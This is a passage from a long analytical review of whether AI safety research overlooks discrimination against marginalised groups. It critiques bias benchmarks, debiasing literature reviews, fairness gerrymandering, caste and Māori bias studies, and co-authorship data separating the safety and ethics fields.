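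However, the result depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. One of the six was BBQ, a bias benchmark with 58,492 questions, and it probably supplied nearly all of the 56,000. The other five test general knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. A few ideas can also produce many questions, because researchers often build bias tests by putting different groups into the same sentence. HolisticBias, one of the datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, has about 460,000 test cases made from 26 sentence templates and some 600 descriptions of people.

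Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 170 test only risks that researchers already understand, a category in which they include bias. They also write that "differential harms to vulnerable populations" rarely make it from ethics research into safety tests. These findings are compatible because bias benchmarks usually test for stereotypes, not for whether a model harms some groups more than others. In one BBQ question, a doctor mentions two patients, one slim and one obese, and the model has to say which of them has had healthy habits recently. The story doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks the slim patient is relying on a stereotype. The question doesn't test whether the model gives obese people worse medical advice, which would be a differential harm. Yu and colleagues point out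 that real medical questions look very different from this one.

The AIR 2024 benchmark takes its categories of harm from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. The best of three earlier safety benchmarks covered 71% of these categories, and discrimination against legally protected groups was among the main omissions. AIR 2024 nominally covers such discrimination. It also has a category for hate and toxicity, where models from 2024 refused between 37% and 95% of harmful requests.

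However, a hate category measures whether a model refuses requests for hateful content, while a discrimination test measures whether it treats one group worse in an ordinary task, such as shortlisting job applicants. A model can refuse every request for racist abuse and still rank applicants with Black-sounding names lower.

Yu and colleagues suggest a way to connect refusal rates to what happens in use:

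calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused 95.1% of the hate and toxicity requests, and such requests made up about 0.14% of a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Multiplying the 4.9% failure rate by that share gives roughly seven failures per 100,000 requests of all kinds. This figure is more informative than the refusal rate, but it measures frequency across all users, so hateful text about a very small group will hardly change it, however badly the text affects people in that group. Yu and colleagues accept that risk depends on severity as well as frequency.

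### Being mentioned, being protected and coming first

People on both sides of this debate tend to confuse three claims: that safety papers mention marginalised groups, that safety measures benefit those groups, and that safety researchers ought to put harms to those groups first. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and someone can consistently accept any one of them and reject the others.

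Counts of papers, datasets and benchmarks can show only whether researchers mention these groups, and the results depend on how broadly safety is defined. Silva and Oduro, using a narrow definition, found almost no mention of race, while Röttger and colleagues, using a broad one, found that almost a quarter of safety datasets were about bias. Part of the difference arises because Röttger and colleagues themselves classed bias datasets as relevant to safety. They say that many relevant datasets never use the word "safety", so their count shows that useful material exists but is little evidence of whether people who call themselves safety researchers produced it.

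Research can mention a group without protecting it. Silva and Oduro warn, against their own side, that a paper can name anti-Blackness without dealing with it properly or improving anyone's life. Conversely, a team that stops a chatbot from writing convincing scam messages may protect elderly people or recent immigrants without naming either group in its paper. To find out whether a safety measure benefits a group, researchers have to compare outcomes for its members with and without the measure.

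*SafetyPrompts* and the other reviews contain no such comparison, but a recent experiment gives a partial answer. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports how accurately five reward models, which score answers during preference training, handled different categories of unsafe content. Discrimination was the weakest category for four of the five, which scored between 76% and 86% on it and between 90% and 96% on information hazards. These models therefore recognise discriminatory content much better than chance, but less reliably than more obviously forbidden material. If developers train chatbots with reward models like these, people who face discrimination may get weaker protection than the overall safety score suggests. The experiment did not measure the effect on users.

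The claim that safety researchers should put these harms first is a judgement about priorities, so no count can establish it. Critics also don't need to make this claim. They could accept that extinction matters more than discrimination and still complain that a team training a chatbot never checked how it treats Black users.

### The argument from severity

Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known defender of ranking catastrophe above discrimination, and critics usually quote only part of what he said. Silva and Oduro quote his comparison up to the words "bias and discrimination". Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) prints the rest of the sentence, where he added that these harms "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". He had earlier told CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. Google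 had forced Gebru out after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, though the company has said she resigned.

Hinton was therefore ranking two harms he considered real. Extinction would kill marginalised people along with everyone else and leave nobody to correct the mistake, whereas a society that discriminates can still reform.

Geoffrey Hinton told PBS that he wanted to talk about AI taking control because many other people were already talking about bias and discrimination. Hall (2023), in *Six Areas of Concern from the 'Godfather of AI'*, reports a speech in which Hinton said that 99 very smart people were trying to improve AI for every one trying to work out how to stop it from taking over. In the same speech, he called bias "relatively easy to fix compared with all the other things". He suggested aiming for a system that is much less biased than whatever it replaces,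 rather than one that is completely unbiased.

The claim that few people work on catastrophe has some support. Silva and Oduro counted 28 conference papers on catastrophic topics and 1,778 on fairness and discrimination, though the 28 exclude the general work on alignment and interpretability that many researchers hope will prevent a catastrophe. Hinton made his claim in 2023, before most of the growth in safety research. His ratio of 99 to one compares people who make AI more capable with safety researchers, so it supports moving people into safety from capability research but not from fairness research.

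The claim that bias is relatively easy to fix is the weakest part of the case. GPT-3 seemed to lose most of its bias against Muslims after OpenAI fine-tuned it, but the bias returned when Hemmatian and Varshney used personal names. "Less biased than what it replaces" is a sensible standard, but a company can apply it only after measuring how biased its human recruiters were, and against which groups. A system could also be fairer than those recruiters on average but worse for disabled applicants.

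Other safety researchers don't think the field has to choose between present harms and extinction risk. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, includes the amplification of discrimination among the harms that AI already causes. He also lists the concentration of expertise and power in a small group of people, more often white men with computer science degrees from the richest countries. Organisers of a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority argued in *Time* that present harms and extinction risk "share a common core". They said that presenting the two as a choice is wrong and makes the shared causes harder to tackle. If they are right, the ranking matters less, because some of the same measures would reduce both kinds of harm.

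### Who decides what counts as severe

Hinton's critics questioned who was doing the ranking. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told Fortune (2023) that it was "a privilege" for him to skip over the discrimination and hate that were already hurting people. Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's ethics team, told Rolling Stone India that people who fear extinction tend to be rich enough, white enough or male enough to escape structural inequality, so other dangers look bigger to them. Silva and Oduro make the same point more generally in their reply about who defines "catastrophe", which they credit to Ahmed and colleagues (2023).

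A defender can answer that someone's position may explain why they notice a danger but does not make the danger any smaller. Chowdhury's remark could be accurate about the people and still have no bearing on whether machines will take over. Extinction would also count as a catastrophe under practically any definition, including one written by the people AI harms today. A broader definition could add discrimination to the list of catastrophes, but it would not remove extinction or determine how the two should rank.

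This answer works for the severity of extinction itself. It does not work for the whole ranking, because that also depends on probability. In its simplest form the comparison uses an expected loss:

expected loss = p × L

where p is the probability of the event and L is the loss if it happens. If AI had a 1% chance of killing eight billion people, the expected loss would be 80 million lives. With a chance of one in a million, it would be 8,000. Hinton's comparison includes no probability, and as Brennan observed of the longtermists and their critics, much of the real disagreement is about that number. Discrimination needs no such estimate of whether it will happen, since it is happening already, though somebody would still have to estimate how much of it AI causes.

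Even if people agreed on a probability, someone would still have to decide how to weigh deaths against the jobs, loans, medical care and sometimes freedom that people lose to discrimination. Here the critics are right that the answer depends on who decides. In a study that Yu and colleagues describe, men rated the same chatbot answers as less toxic than women did, and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in them than white participants did. A benchmark that uses the majority's rating can leave out the judgement of the people most exposed to a harm.

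Safety researchers have also done little to measure severity. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades. Most of the other 22 rely on the researchers' own judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. The benchmarks mainly test for everyday harms, so these findings do not refute the claim that extinction would be worse. They do suggest that when safety researchers rank one everyday harm above another, they often have little justification for the ranking.

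Ranking harms is also different from deciding what to work on next, which should depend mainly on how much harm an extra month of work would prevent. Hinton's view that bias is relatively easy to fix would be a reason to fix it soon, since a month spent on an easy problem should achieve more than a month spent on a hard one. It would justify leaving bias alone only if others were already fixing it in the products people use, and Ghosh and Wilson found that this rarely happens.

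The severity argument therefore justifies the priorities of some safety researchers better than others. Someone who studies how to stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon can reasonably leave racial bias to colleagues, but people who train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests cannot. Checking their results separately for speakers of African American English would probably take a small part of the project's time, and they could do it while still believing that extinction is the more serious harm.

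## What ten years of debiasing research covered and left undone

A safety researcher who leaves racial bias to colleagues relies on fairness research to study the people at risk and produce fixes that companies can use. Ghosh and Wilson, who work in fairness research, argue that it often does neither. They reviewed ten years of papers and found that most researchers studied gender, very few studied groups such as oppressed castes or people who stutter, and only about one paper in ten explained how to put its findings into a working system.

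### A warning from 2020

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) had made part of this complaint five years earlier. It examined 146 papers on "bias" in natural language processing and found that researchers often didn't explain what they meant by the word. They used "racial bias", for example, for at least three problems: a model linking Black people's names with unpleasant words, a program scoring the emotion in a sentence differently because it contained a name typical of Black Americans, and a filter rating tweets in African American English as more offensive. The filter affects what Black people write, while the other two problems affect text about them, so fixing one may do nothing for the others.

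Blodgett and colleagues also compared the harm each paper gave as its motive with the harm its method addressed. Thirty papers mentioned allocative harm, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some researchers measured a stereotype inside a model and suggested it might later distort résumé filtering, without checking whether it did.

This shortage seems to affect language research more than fairness research as a whole. In a collection of 1,778 fairness papers from 2020 to 2025, mostly from general machine learning conferences, Silva classified 883 as mainly about allocative fairness.

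Blodgett and colleagues recommended that researchers draw on what other disciplines know about language and social hierarchy, state which behaviours harm whom and why, and work with the communities that a system affects. The paper had more than 1,400 citations when Ghosh and Wilson wrote their review, but they found only three papers that explicitly referred to its recommendations when defining bias.

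### How Ghosh and Wilson chose and read the papers

Ghosh and Wilson searched the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (*ACL), the fairness conference FAccT, and two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. They looked for papers from 2014 onwards that combined a term such as "AI" or "large language model" with "bias", "harm" or "stereotype". They found 208 papers from *ACL and 19 from FAccT, and took the first 250 Google Scholar results each for NeurIPS and AAAI, for a total of 727. They then removed papers on unrelated kinds of bias, such as a model's preference for whichever answer comes first, and coded the remaining 189 in January 2025.

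Of the 189 papers, 155 (82%) did not define bias in words. Sixty-one of these gave examples instead, such as a translation program that assumes a doctor is a man. The other 94 relied on a formula. One of those formulas is the normalised stereotype score:

nss = min(ss, 100 − ss) / 0.5

Here ss is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that reverses the stereotype. A model that prefers each kind half the time scores 100, which counts as unbiased. A model scores 80 whether it prefers the stereotype 60% or 40% of the time.

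A formula like this is a kind of definition, and more exact than most people could give in words, so "82% gave no definition" makes the field sound vaguer than it is. But the formula doesn't show why a score of 80 is bad for anyone, or whether the same bias in the opposite direction would be equally bad, and an engineer would need to know both when deciding whether to apply a fix.

It is also hard to tell whether researchers have improved at defining bias since 2020. Ghosh and Wilson say in their abstract that 94 of the 155 papers without a definition are from the last five years, but in their introduction they say 74 of 136. They don't say in either place how many papers from those years did define bias.

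### Why so many researchers study gender

The table shows the aspects of identity that Ghosh and Wilson found most often. A paper can count towards several rows.

| Aspect of identity | Papers, out of 189 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 151 | 79.9% |
| Race or ethnicity | 57 | 30.2% |
| Age | 39 | 20.6% |
| Religion | 36 | 19.1% |
| Nationality | 25 | 13.2% |

Fifty-eight papers studied only gender. Of the 151 papers that covered gender, 138 treated it as binary, and 114 of those acknowledged this as a limitation.

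*Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023), an earlier review of 273 papers, found a similar but weaker pattern. It reported that gender made up 48% of the types of bias in those papers, against 15% for race, 10% for ethnicity and 5% for disability. These percentages come from a table whose entries add up to 239, so the share of all 273 papers that dealt with gender is nearer 42%. The table also seems to give each paper one main type of bias, whereas Ghosh and Wilson counted every type a paper covered, which would explain much of the difference between the two reviews.

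Researchers study gender largely because they have the data. Several popular datasets label people as male or female, and English marks gender in a few common words, which makes one standard debiasing method easy to apply. A researcher takes a sentence such as "He is a doctor", adds a copy with "she" in place of "he", and trains the model on both so that each job appears equally often with each pronoun. No similar list of word pairs exists for caste or autism. Two widely used tests of gender stereotypes also draw on US labour statistics, which record how many women work in each occupation. This helps explain why 37 of the papers focused on gender and jobs.

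Some researchers called gender only a "running example" and said their method should work for other biases too. It is reasonable to try a new method first where the measurements are best, but failing to test it elsewhere is a problem because, as Gupta and colleagues observed, methods for one kind of bias may not generalise well to others. Ghosh and Wilson think a method built around two opposite labels is a particularly poor model for race or disability, because it encourages researchers to reduce those to two labels as well.

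Even research on gender has large gaps. More than 90% of the papers that Gupta and colleagues reviewed dealt with English. Ghosh's doctoral dissertation, *Exploring Representational Harms of Generative AI Systems upon Historically Marginalized Populations* (2026), includes tests of ChatGPT on Bengali, which uses the same pronoun for men and women. When translating into English, ChatGPT used "he" for engineers and "she" for nurses. It also tended to use "she" for anyone who was cooking, whatever their job. A later version still assigned genders in this way. Tests that use only English sentences would miss this problem because it arises in translation.

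### Fairness gerrymandering

A system can be fair on each characteristic that researchers test and still treat some people very unfairly. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Suppose 400 equally qualified people apply for a job, 100 from each of four groups, and a program shortlists 120 of them.

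| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| White applicants | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Total | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

A Black woman has one-fifth of a Black man's chance of reaching the shortlist, even though separate tests for racial and gender bias show no gap.

Testing every combination of characteristics is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics can define 1,024 groups. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard in the worst case, but found that ordinary machine learning methods can often do it in practice. In their approach, a "Learner" proposes a decision rule, an "Auditor" searches for the subgroup that the rule treats worst, and the Learner adjusts the rule before the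 next search. On a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected characteristics, they produced rules that had similar false positive rates across a very large collection of subgroups and still predicted usefully.

Their standard has a weakness for small groups. It multiplies the size of the unfairness by the group's share of the population:

share of population × |rate for everyone − rate for the group| ≤ γ

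where γ is the largest value that the tester will accept. For the Black women in the example, the result is 0.25 × 0.20, or 0.05, so the program fails if γ is 0.02. But if a group made up 1% of applicants and the program never shortlisted any of them, the result would be 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.003, and the program would pass. Some limit of this sort is unavoidable, since any imperfect program is unfair to the "group" made up of the people it misjudged. Still, many marginalised groups are small, and this limit protects them least.

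The problem also occurs outside invented examples. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, describes research in which common debiasing methods often passed a fairness test for each characteristic separately but failed it for combinations. In Ghosh's dissertation, software for detecting explicit images gave AI-generated pictures of "a woman from Venezuela" an average sexual-content score of 0.77, against 0.16 for "a woman from the UK". A comparison of all women with all men would hide that difference. Only 34 of the 189 papers in Ghosh and Wilson's review studied gender together with race or ethnicity.

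Ghosh and Wilson use "fairness gerrymandering" more loosely than Kearns and colleagues do. They worry that a developer will make a system fair to women but leave it biased against groups that nobody tested, such as oppressed castes. An Auditor could not detect this bias because it can search only characteristics that someone has recorded.

They also write that a narrow focus on gender "actively causes harm" to other marginalised groups by widening the gap between them and women. That claim goes further than their evidence. If a repair reduces gender bias and leaves caste bias unchanged, people from oppressed castes are further behind women but no worse off than before. They would be worse off only if the repair increased caste bias, or if the company stopped testing because the repair had worked for gender. Both could happen, but a count of papers cannot show how often they do.

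### Groups that the usual tests miss

A few papers in Ghosh and Wilson's review dealt with less commonly studied subjects: caste, speech recognition for people who stutter, lesser-known dialects of Arabic and German, and the depiction of teenagers. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, a 2025 study of caste and religion, describes caste as almost entirely neglected in research on language model fairness, although it is central to social rank in much of South Asia. *FairI Tales* (2025) evaluates bias and stereotypes in Indian contexts more broadly.

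Researchers who study race often don't specify which racial groups they mean. Of the 254 papers Silva identified as focusing on race, 137 mentioned only "racial or ethnic minorities" in their abstracts. As in the gerrymandering problem, a fix that helps minorities on average could still fail one particular group.

Researchers often attribute their narrow focus to a lack of datasets. Ghosh addressed this for caste by producing the data himself. He had Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator, make 100 pictures for each of several descriptions, including "a person from India". He used another program to measure how closely the sets of pictures resembled each other, on a scale where 1 means identical. The pictures of "a person from India" scored 0.76 against those of a Brahmin, a member of the highest-ranked caste group, and 0.63 against those of a "low-caste" person. They scored 0.37 against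 those of a Dalit, a member of the communities once called "untouchable".

When Ghosh added "at work" to the descriptions, most of the pictures of Brahmins and of unspecified Indians showed someone at a desk, writing or using a computer. The pictures of people from oppressed castes showed them laying bricks, sweeping streets or carrying loads, and none showed desk work.

The pictures of people at work are better evidence of a stereotype than the similarity score of 0.37. About 81% of the Dalit pictures in the first experiment showed crowds instead of one person, and 91% contained the colour blue, which Dalit political movements have used for decades. Both features would lower the score even if the pictures were not demeaning. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is also an old model. Still, the experiment shows that one researcher can test for caste bias without waiting for someone else to build a dataset.

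The usual bias measures hardly registered the groups studied in New Zealand. Yogarajan, Dobbie and Keegan (2025), in *Debiasing large language models*, collected 101 short texts that a model had written about Māori, Pacific and white New Zealanders. Three human readers agreed that 41 of the texts portrayed the person negatively. A bias measure from HELM, a set of tests that Stanford researchers developed, gave all 101 texts a score of zero, meaning no bias. The measure looks for words from fixed lists, which mostly reflect social groups in the United States and Europe.

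Yogarajan and colleagues then had 12 models write 576 more texts, and HELM gave only two of them a score above zero. One of the two, which human readers rated as neutral, described a Māori person as "tangata whenua", a Māori term for the people of the land. A sentence that described Pacific people as savages and cannibals scored zero. Not every negative text is biased, so we can't tell from these results how much bias HELM missed. But a score of zero did not mean that a text was fair, and a company that relied on HELM could easily have thought it did.

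According to Yogarajan and colleagues, almost all existing debiasing techniques also need a list of words chosen in advance. Using one in New Zealand would require new lists, which they argue should be drawn up in consultation with the communities concerned.

### Twenty papers with advice on use

Of the 189 papers Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 163 (86%) offered a new debiasing method or benchmark, but only 20 (10.6%) gave any practical advice on using their findings in a real system. Ghosh and Wilson call this a last-mile gap and consider it perhaps their strongest finding.

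Many of the researchers had published their code and data, but Ghosh and Wilson don't accept this as a substitute for advice. Code allows another researcher to repeat an experiment, and the instructions that came with it, if there were any, usually explained what each file contained and how to run it. A company's engineers would also want to know whether the method slows the product down, whether it works in other languages, and whether they must retrain the model. A business that rents access to someone else's model cannot use a method that requires changes inside the model.

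Ghosh and Wilson praise a 2024 paper by Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, who found that gender bias in Stable Diffusion extended beyond the faces in a picture and examined how it related to the nouns in a prompt. Wu and colleagues made recommendations for developers of image generators and advised users on how to word their prompts to avoid biased pictures until the developers improved the model. Ghosh and Wilson also praise Luccioni and colleagues, who built a public website where people can compare how image generators depict different professions.

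To encourage more of this, Ghosh and Wilson propose that researchers attach a one-page fact sheet to each paper. They adapted the idea from "model cards", which describe a model's intended uses and limits. The sheet asks researchers to describe:

- which biases the method reduces, and how they defined success
- which systems, cultures and languages it suits, and where nobody should use it
- which people it could harm, and whether they tested for increases in other biases
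- how much computing it needs, and whether it changes the model during training or only when the model is in use
- what maintenance it requires, and when it might stop working

The question about other biases is especially useful because it would make researchers check for some of the gerrymandering that a test on gender alone would miss. The sheet would also take little effort, but Ghosh and Wilson did not test whether engineers would read it or whether methods with good instructions reach products more often. Good documentation is unlikely to persuade a company that sees no benefit in reducing a bias.

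### What a missing paragraph can prove

Ghosh and Wilson acknowledge that the finding about the 20 papers describes what researchers wrote, while the last-mile gap concerns what companies did. They cannot be certain that no company used these methods, since researchers and developers may have talked after publication, which a paper would not record. It is also possible that no company used them, because nothing in the review shows that any of the 20 papers changed a product.

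There are innocent reasons for leaving out practical advice. All four groups of conferences limit the length of papers, so researchers may have cut the discussion of use to keep their tables. Ghosh and Wilson sympathise but think a short, incomplete plan would still have been better than none. Some papers also had little need for a plan, because the 163 include benchmarks as well as debiasing methods, and a benchmark can be useful to a company without an installation guide. Ghosh and Wilson don't report how many papers offered a debiasing method, which would be the right number to compare with the 20. But they counted advice to ordinary users as well as to developers, so fewer than 20 papers may have told companies what to do.

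Ghosh and Wilson's search terms probably affected the result too. FAccT attracts researchers who study the use of AI in society, but only 19 of its papers reached the screening stage. The search could have missed a FAccT paper about "discrimination" by an "algorithm" because it lacked the right terms. Ghosh and Wilson mention missing one relevant paper, on how image generators depict South Asia, for a similar reason.

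They rejected a broader search because 71% of a sample of 50 results were irrelevant. But the search they used was about as inaccurate, since they removed 538 of its 727 papers (74%) during screening. The broader search might have found many more relevant papers. They also left out journals and most preprints, and did not set out to collect companies' own reports, which are the most likely place to find an account of a repair in use.

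The review also doesn't compare debiasing papers with papers on other topics. If only one in ten papers on translation or image recognition explains how to use its results, then debiasing researchers are no different from others at these conferences. Safety papers would be the most useful comparison, but nobody seems to have coded them for practical advice. Silva's figures suggest that the contents of papers don't predict adoption well. Safety papers use evidence from deployed systems even more rarely than ethics papers do, yet preference training and guardrails are standard in chatbots.

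Ghosh and Wilson also argue that commonly used systems still show biases that researchers have reported reducing in experiments. This is evidence about products, so it bears more directly on the gap, but it fits two explanations. Companies may never have tried the methods, or they may have tried them and found that they did not work outside the laboratory. Better instructions would help only in the first case. Someone would have to interview the engineers or trace particular methods into particular products to find out which explanation is right.

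### How much attention each field gives to race

Ghosh and Wilson's review and Silva's count allow a rough comparison of debiasing research with safety research, but only for race. Of the 450 papers Silva found that mention race, eight were safety papers and 442 were ethics papers.

| Set of papers | Total | What the coders read | Papers that study or mention race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias papers (Ghosh and Wilson) | 189 | Whole papers | 57 (30.2%) |
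| Ethics papers (Silva) | 4,226 | Titles and abstracts | 442 (10.5%) |
| Safety papers (Silva) | 2,182 | Titles and abstracts | 8 (0.4%) |

The 30.2% and 0.4% figures are not directly comparable, so dividing one by the other does not show that debiasing researchers pay race about 80 times as much attention. Ghosh and Wilson selected papers because they were about bias, harm or stereotypes, so a high figure is expected. They also read whole papers, where race may appear in a table or a single experiment, and counted ethnicity along with race.

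Comparing 10.5% with 0.4% is fairer, because the same model coded both sets of papers in the same way. By this measure, ethics researchers mention race about 28 times as often. Part of the gap arises because Silva classified most work on social bias as ethics. Counting mentions also overstates attention to race, since 190 of the 442 ethics papers refer to it only as an attribute in a dataset.

The ethics figure is low partly because the category is broad. It includes 949 papers mainly about privacy and 190 on copyright and related questions, few of which have reason to discuss race. If all 442 papers that mention race came from the 1,778 on fairness and discrimination, the share there would be about 25%, not far from Ghosh and Wilson's 30.2%. The true share must be somewhat lower, since a few of the 442 deal with other topics, such as policing. By either count, race appears in roughly a quarter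 of fairness research, and it is much rarer in safety research as Silva defined it.

These proportions may already be out of date. Ghosh and Wilson finished collecting papers in January 2025. By Silva's approximate count, 79 papers from 2020 to 2025 focused on race in language models or other generative AI, 37 of which appeared in 2025.

There are no counts to compare for other groups, because Silva counted only work on race, and Ghosh and Wilson gave examples of work on overlooked groups without counting it. Their question about whether safety research covers marginalised groups differently therefore has a partial answer for race, but none yet for the groups they were most worried about.

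## Whether concern about catastrophe crowds out concern about discrimination

Safety researchers neglect race, and many fairness researchers think safety research also takes money, people and attention away from work on discrimination. Some safety researchers complain in turn that calls for justice give engineers nothing they can build. Roytburg and Miller call these the distraction argument and the scoping argument, and think they help explain why the two fields so seldom work together.

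### The two complaints

The distraction argument is that talent, funding and attention are limited, so devoting them to a catastrophe that may never happen leaves less for harms that are already happening, many of which fall on marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", because those groups must wait until somebody has dealt with the speculative risks. Bristow and colleagues report a more specific grievance among AI ethics researchers, who see the people working on existential risk as better organised, better at recruiting students and better at getting sympathisers into influential jobs. Some on the other side dispute that this imbalance exists.

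Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the popular version of the argument into steps. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

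Swoboda and colleagues found the claim that concern about catastrophe crowds out concern about discrimination "largely unsupported". They thought ChatGPT's success explained the investment in AI more simply. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, so companies evidently still worry about present harms that damage their brands. California's governor also signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

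Some of this evidence is out of date. California and New York both adopted laws on frontier AI in 2025, which Silva and Oduro cite as signs that political attention has moved towards catastrophe. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in AI development because of such risks. A bigger problem is that none of the four effects concerns research grants or careers, so refuting them does little to refute Roytburg and Miller's version. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about present harms might work on removing bias from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider ineffective.

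The scoping argument is that telling an engineer a system should be "just" or "inclusive" is not useful enough, because the engineer still has to decide what to change in the data or the model. This is a reasonable criticism of some work in AI ethics but a poor description of most fairness research. An engineer can easily write a test for a limit on the gap between two groups' shortlisting rates, and more than two thirds of the ethics papers that Silva coded used automated metrics. Aligning a model with "human values" is also no more specific a goal than justice until someone decides whose values count.

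The argument may seem stronger to safety researchers because of the papers they are likely to see. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classified papers from both fields and found 163 that either combined the two fields' concerns or engaged closely with the other field's arguments. Depending on which of three types these papers belonged to, 42–50% dealt with discrimination, exclusion or toxicity as a risk, compared with 35% of all other papers. But only 18–25% offered ways to measure or reduce unfairness, compared with 30% of the others. These differences could be due to chance. If they are real, a safety researcher who knows fairness research only through such papers would read a lot about discrimination but relatively little about how to reduce it.

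### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the safety and ethics fields are by looking at who writes papers together. From 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that were not mainly about either subject, leaving 6,442.

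The keywords also decided how they labelled each paper:

score = safety keyword matches / all keyword matches

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper from 0 (only ethics keywords) to 1 (only safety keywords) and classed anything in between as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They labelled authors in the same way, by combining the scores of each author's papers.

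Roytburg and Miller then dropped the 78% of authors who had only one paper in the collection, and linked every pair of remaining authors who had written a paper together. They measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of links that joined two authors from the same field, which was 83.1%. They conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

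That conclusion doesn't fit their own labels. Of the 4,564 authors who remained, 2,328 (51%) were mixed. An author with only safety keywords can't have co-written a paper with an author who has only ethics keywords, because any keyword in the joint paper would make one of them mixed. If Roytburg and Miller had counted only links between unmixed authors, homophily would have been 100%.

Their other figures suggest what happened. They report homophily of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. For every link between the fields, this implies 0.735/0.265, or 2.77, links within safety and 0.682/0.318, or 2.14, within ethics. The overall figure is then

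(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.83

which matches theirs, but only if everyone in the calculation belongs to one field or the other. Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to whichever field their keywords favoured, though they don't explain this step.

The 83.1% therefore does not measure how many people work on both subjects. Two authors who have each published on safety and fairness count as a link within safety if both lean towards safety. Authors do still favour their own side, since random pairing would give only about 51%. But half of the regular authors have used the vocabulary of both fields, so the fields overlap. The keywords probably exaggerate this overlap, because "explainability" counts as a safety term and "transparency" as an ethics term. Someone who studies how to explain loan decisions could be counted as working on both without any interest in catastrophe.

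Roytburg and Miller also report that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors are on 88.1% of the shortest chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% were still on 86.4%. Authors with many co-authors connect almost any two groups of researchers, so the concentration is little evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics.

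Chain lengths are better evidence of a gap, though a small one. Chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are further from one another than from safety researchers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of 3,555 papers rather than their co-authorship. The papers came from two ethics conferences and a collection of safety research that included preprints. They classed 95.4% as disengaged from the other field, and found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to it. Only 32 papers rejected the other field outright (1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers). The smaller figures are rough because a language model assigned these classes, and its labels agreed only moderately with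 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's own until they revised some of theirs after reading the explanations it generated.

The fact that safety and fairness researchers seldom write papers together does not prove that their fields compete. Dentists and heart surgeons seldom write papers together either, and that is not evidence that one group takes the other's money. Safety and fairness research might compete where they are funded from the same budget, but finding out would require looking at how that budget is divided.

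### What happened to fairness research as safety grew

In Silva's count, ethics kept its 5–7% share of accepted papers as safety research took off, and the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020, when there were 318, and 2025. This suggests that safety research is not crowding out fairness research, which should otherwise have lost ground.

The share of ethics papers at the main machine learning and language conferences fell to 4.2% in 2025, which offers some support for crowding out. However, the share was probably only about 3% in 2020, so it seems to have risen and then lost part of the gain. The 2020 estimate assumes that most of the 138 papers at specialist ethics conferences that year were ethics papers, which leaves about 200 of the 318 ethics papers among the 6,808 papers at the main conferences. Counting all ethics papers also overstates the amount of work on discrimination,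 since almost half of those at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, are about privacy.

These counts cannot show how much fairness research people would have published if safety research had not grown. Following individual authors over time would be a better test. Roytburg and Miller's data could show whether authors who published on both subjects moved from fairness to safety, did the reverse, or kept working on both.

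### Whether warnings of extinction change what people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument as it applies to public attention. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

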